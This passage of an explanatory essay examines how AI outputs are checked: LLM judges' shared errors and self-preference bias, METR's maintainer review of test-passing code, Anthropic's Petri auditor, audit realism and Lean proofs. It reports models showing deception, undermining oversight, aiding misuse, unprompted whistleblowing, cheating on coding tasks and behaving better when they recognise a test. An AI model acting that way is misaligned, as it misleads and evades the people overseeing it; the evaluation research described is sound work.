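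Changing to another company's model may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of judge made many of the same errors. Shared training data could explain this, but so could incomplete criteria or disagreement among the people who supplied the correct verdicts.

Judges also tend to favour answers from models in their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges ranked the same answers. Giving the judges explicit criteria made almost no difference. Afrasyab found a similar preference, large enough to change which model looked safest. But not every judge has this preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio for each judge, which is above 1 if the judge over-credits models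 from its own family. On HealthBench, the ratios ranged from 1.22 for a small Gemma model to 0.72 for one Llama model.

Farrow and colleagues had graders from three developers score many of the same planted errors, and a tie was the most common result for each developer's graders. This suggests that shared training is not the whole problem. The missing criteria explain the ties better than a shared mistake does.

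Ghafouri's results are also less worrying than they first appear. Combining six judges raised discrimination only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to 0.85, and she concludes that their errors largely overlap. An apparent preference for agents from the judge's own family disappeared once she accounted for the kind of error. Her detection rates make it possible to check the overlap for each kind. If four of six judges make a majority and each judge errs independently at the average rate, the vote should catch the share in the last column:

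| Planted error | Average judge | Majority vote | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims an order it never placed | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Ignores a laboratory result | 78% | 85% | 88% |
| Misreports a value from the record | 49% | 35% | 33% |

Within each kind of error, the vote did about as well as a vote of independent judges would. If the judges had all missed the same cases, it would have caught no more than the average judge. But the judges had trouble with the same kinds of error, and voting reduced detection of the hardest kind because most of them usually missed it.

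Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain those misses. In nine of the 40 explanations Ghafouri read for "safe" verdicts, the judge had detected that a reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. Her rule-based program was more reliable here, catching 70% of misreported values. Together with the majority vote, it caught 97% of all planted errors. Someone with clinical knowledge still has to supply the rules. Hers cover short tasks in a simulated record system, where the required steps are fairly easy to list.

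### Code that passes its tests

Software developers have long used automatic tests, which avoid a model grader's leniency because they only run the code. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for coding models, uses real problems from open-source projects. A model changes the code, and the change counts as correct if the project's tests pass.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wanted to know whether the people who run such projects would accept these changes. Its staff first reviewed one model's code on 18 tasks. For a larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

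Maintainers can be too strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would count as 50% of the human standard. Even after this correction, roughly half of the models' changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 24 percentage points lower on average than scores based on the tests.

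The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code. Some changes didn't fix the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests should have caught the first two kinds of failure. The third depends on what the maintainers want, which a model might learn from the project's guidelines and past reviews.

The share of bad code has probably fallen since the study, whose newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. Progress between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already mostly in code quality.

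Tests can also be too strict, because developers often write them to check one particular solution. OpenAI found such tests in coding benchmarks and says they have recently become easier to detect. They seem to have been rare in METR's sample. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid solution for only one of 27 problems.

### Automated auditors

A grader or a test suite waits for somebody to choose the inputs. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates part of that choice too. Anthropic describes three stages:

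1. A seed instruction tells an auditor model what kind of situation to explore.
2. The auditor talks to the model under test. It can invent tools and their results, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.
3. A judge model scores the transcript on several scales, so that researchers can start with the most interesting ones.

In its first large run, Petri tested 14 models with 111 seeds. According to Anthropic, the tests drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, help with misuse, and whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing without being asked. Anthropic considers whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current models, partly because a confused model could leak private information (Open Source For You, *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits*).

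Researchers already worried about these behaviours. Petri added many specific conversations that triggered them, which people would have needed far longer to write and read. Anthropic says it has used Petri in its checks of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

The auditor's searches still start from the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, has over 170 and lets users add their own. An auditor can take a seed in directions its author hadn't considered, but it will rarely find a risk unrelated to any of the seeds. A pharmacist worried about drug interactions could write a seed about them and have the auditor invent hundreds of patients.

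Knowledge of how people use a model also makes the tests more believable, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often Petri's coding conversations seemed more realistic than real ones. The rate was 4.6% at first, far below the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. The rate at which models cheated on the tasks didn't change significantly, so in this case the unrealistic tests had not given a misleading result.

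### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can do all the work of recognising errors. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program at its core verifies that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether the argument seems plausible or whether a person or a model wrote it.

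Computer checking makes it possible to trust AI-written proofs that are too long for anyone to read comfortably. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

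The expert's remaining task is to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. For Navier–Stokes, this includes checking how the statement defines a solution, smoothness and the outside force. A claim about a fluid with no outside force would be a different theorem, and a checker cannot determine which one a mathematician wanted.

A small slip can change the meaning of a mathematical statement. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Without the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model trying to prove that version would fail, and somebody would probably notice.

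Making contradictory assumptions is the opposite mistake, and a more dangerous one. If a statement assumes that a number is both greater and less than zero, any conclusion follows from it, and Lean will accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem. In a long statement, such a contradiction may be spread over several definitions. The reader also has to know Lean's conventions. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula that looks familiar to a mathematician may not mean what it would on paper.
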